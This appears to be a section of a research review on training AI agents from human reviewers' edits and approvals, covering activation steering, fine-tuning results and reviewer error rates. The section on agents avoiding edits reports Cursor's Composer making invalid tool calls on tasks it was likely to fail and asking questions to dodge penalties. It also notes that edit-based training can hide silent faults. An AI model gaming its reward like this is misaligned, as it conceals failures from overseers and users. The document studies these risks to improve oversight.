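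Despite the title, the overseer was a fixed rule, not a person. With access to the right answer, the rule flagged each unnecessary question and supplied the correct action. An independent annotator who judged 60 cases agreed with it closely (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Real reviewers don't have an answer key, so their interventions would be less consistent.

Only five of the 13 model families considered were suitable. Most of the others either always asked questions or never did. For these five, the labels separated clear requests where the model asked a question from those where it acted. A simple classifier found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished the two. Pushing the activity along that direction just before the answer turned 72% to 100% of new unnecessary questions into actions.

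This took a strong push, as a milder one worked only 12% to 20% of the time in four of the models, though it worked 75% of the time in Phi-4. Pushing in random directions at the same places had no effect, but Zavattari and colleagues tested this only with the milder push.

In four of the five models, the internal activity indicated that the request was clear even when the model asked about it. Training those models to recognise ambiguity would have targeted an ability they already had.

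A temporary push during use worked well in Qwen2.5 3B, the model tested most. Failures fell from 86–95 per 200 cases to 16–24, although the agent acted on slightly more requests that really were ambiguous. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the overseer intervene more often.

Permanent changes were less predictable. Zavattari and colleagues trained each model on the rule's corrections, changing either all the layers or only those around the place they had found. A model passed if it needed far fewer interventions, still asked necessary questions and kept its general abilities.

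| Model | Passes when changing only the located layers | Passes when changing all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training all the layers passed nine of 13 times, and the targeted change passed four. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules in advance to predict which would work, and both rules failed.

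An agent's mistakes sometimes come from the software around the model. In an earlier test, agents asked a question, got an answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of cases. In the two models that were rechecked, the problem disappeared once the software included the agent's own question in the conversation history. Training on reviewers' corrections would have treated this software fault as a fault in the model.

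### Approvals from people who didn't read the proposal

Imitation, cost and stored notes all treat an unedited draft as a good one. Imitation would therefore train the agent to copy the faulty replies that physicians in the patient-message simulation sent unedited. Preference pairs avoid this problem because *y′* and *y* are the same when a draft is unedited, so the two halves of the formula cancel out and the model learns nothing from it.

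The experiments by Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues can't show how much damage reviewers do by approving drafts they haven't read, because their simulated users checked every draft. A company could have someone check a random sample of unedited proposals and use only the ones that pass as good examples, or give unedited proposals less weight when the sample contains many errors.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system in use for auditing shipping records. People still review every case, although they can see the agent's answer and may anchor on it. The plan is to let cases skip review when the agent is confident, as its accuracy improves. Unless people reviewed a random sample of those cases, nobody would find out when the agent was confident but wrong.

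### Edits that teach the reviewer's mistakes and tastes

The reviewer described earlier repairs 55% of faulty proposals and breaks 3.75% of sound ones. If the agent gets 20% of its proposals wrong, about 79% of the edits that affect correctness are repairs. If it gets only 3% wrong, the reviewer makes about 16 repairs and introduces 36 errors per 1,000 proposals, so more than two-thirds of those edits would train the agent to make mistakes. Training on the same reviewer's edits could therefore improve a weak agent at first and later make it worse.

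Random slips may partly cancel out over many edits, but consistent misunderstandings and matters of taste won't. Many of the translation students' unnecessary edits, for example, came from their preferences.

Recorded reasons could help separate these cases. *AgentClick* stores corrections with the user's reasons. In a demonstration, a user asked for emojis and a lighter tone in one email, and the agent used them in the next without being told. There was no controlled user study. According to Shahid and colleagues, CHAP's records can also include tags, so a developer could leave out edits that reviewers had tagged as matters of taste.

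Another defence is to wait for more evidence before changing anything. *Trace2Policy* changes a rule only after at least five similar errors, then tests the new rule on past cases. This protects against a single careless edit, but not against a reviewer who makes the same mistake five times. PROSE checks each note against the user's other texts. This added less than two points to its score, though its users were simulated and had consistent preferences.

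### Agents that learn to avoid edits

If training penalises edits, it penalises only the errors that reviewers notice. It would remove visible faults and leave hidden ones, even if the agent had no intention to deceive. Reviewers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues corrected only 39% of the silent faults, so training on their edits would have counted much of the faulty code as successful.

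The targeted change to Gemma shows that a fall in corrections can be misleading. After the change, the model acted on all 100 clear requests, but it also acted on all 100 ambiguous ones because it had stopped asking questions.

The company behind Cursor, a commercial code editor, similarly trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's changes stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

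But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The team had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also started asking questions instead of making risky changes, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team began counting invalid calls as failures. It also noticed the drop in code changes through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Both behaviors, though they didn't disguise bad work as good work, show that a model can learn to exploit gaps in how a company scores users' responses.

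Tying rewards to later outcomes makes it harder for agents to succeed with work that only looks right. Cursor's measure of whether code survives partly does this, though bad code also survives if nobody reads it. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit the software around another agent and rewards it based on how well that agent performs when rerun. These edits come from an AI rather than a human reviewer. The reward also doesn't yet cover unseen tasks, so an edit could fix one task and break another.

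For the 400-unit order, the outcome might be whether the workshop ran out of parts or had some left over in spring. That would test both the agent's proposal and the reviewer's cut to 250, but the company would have to wait months and allow for changes in demand.
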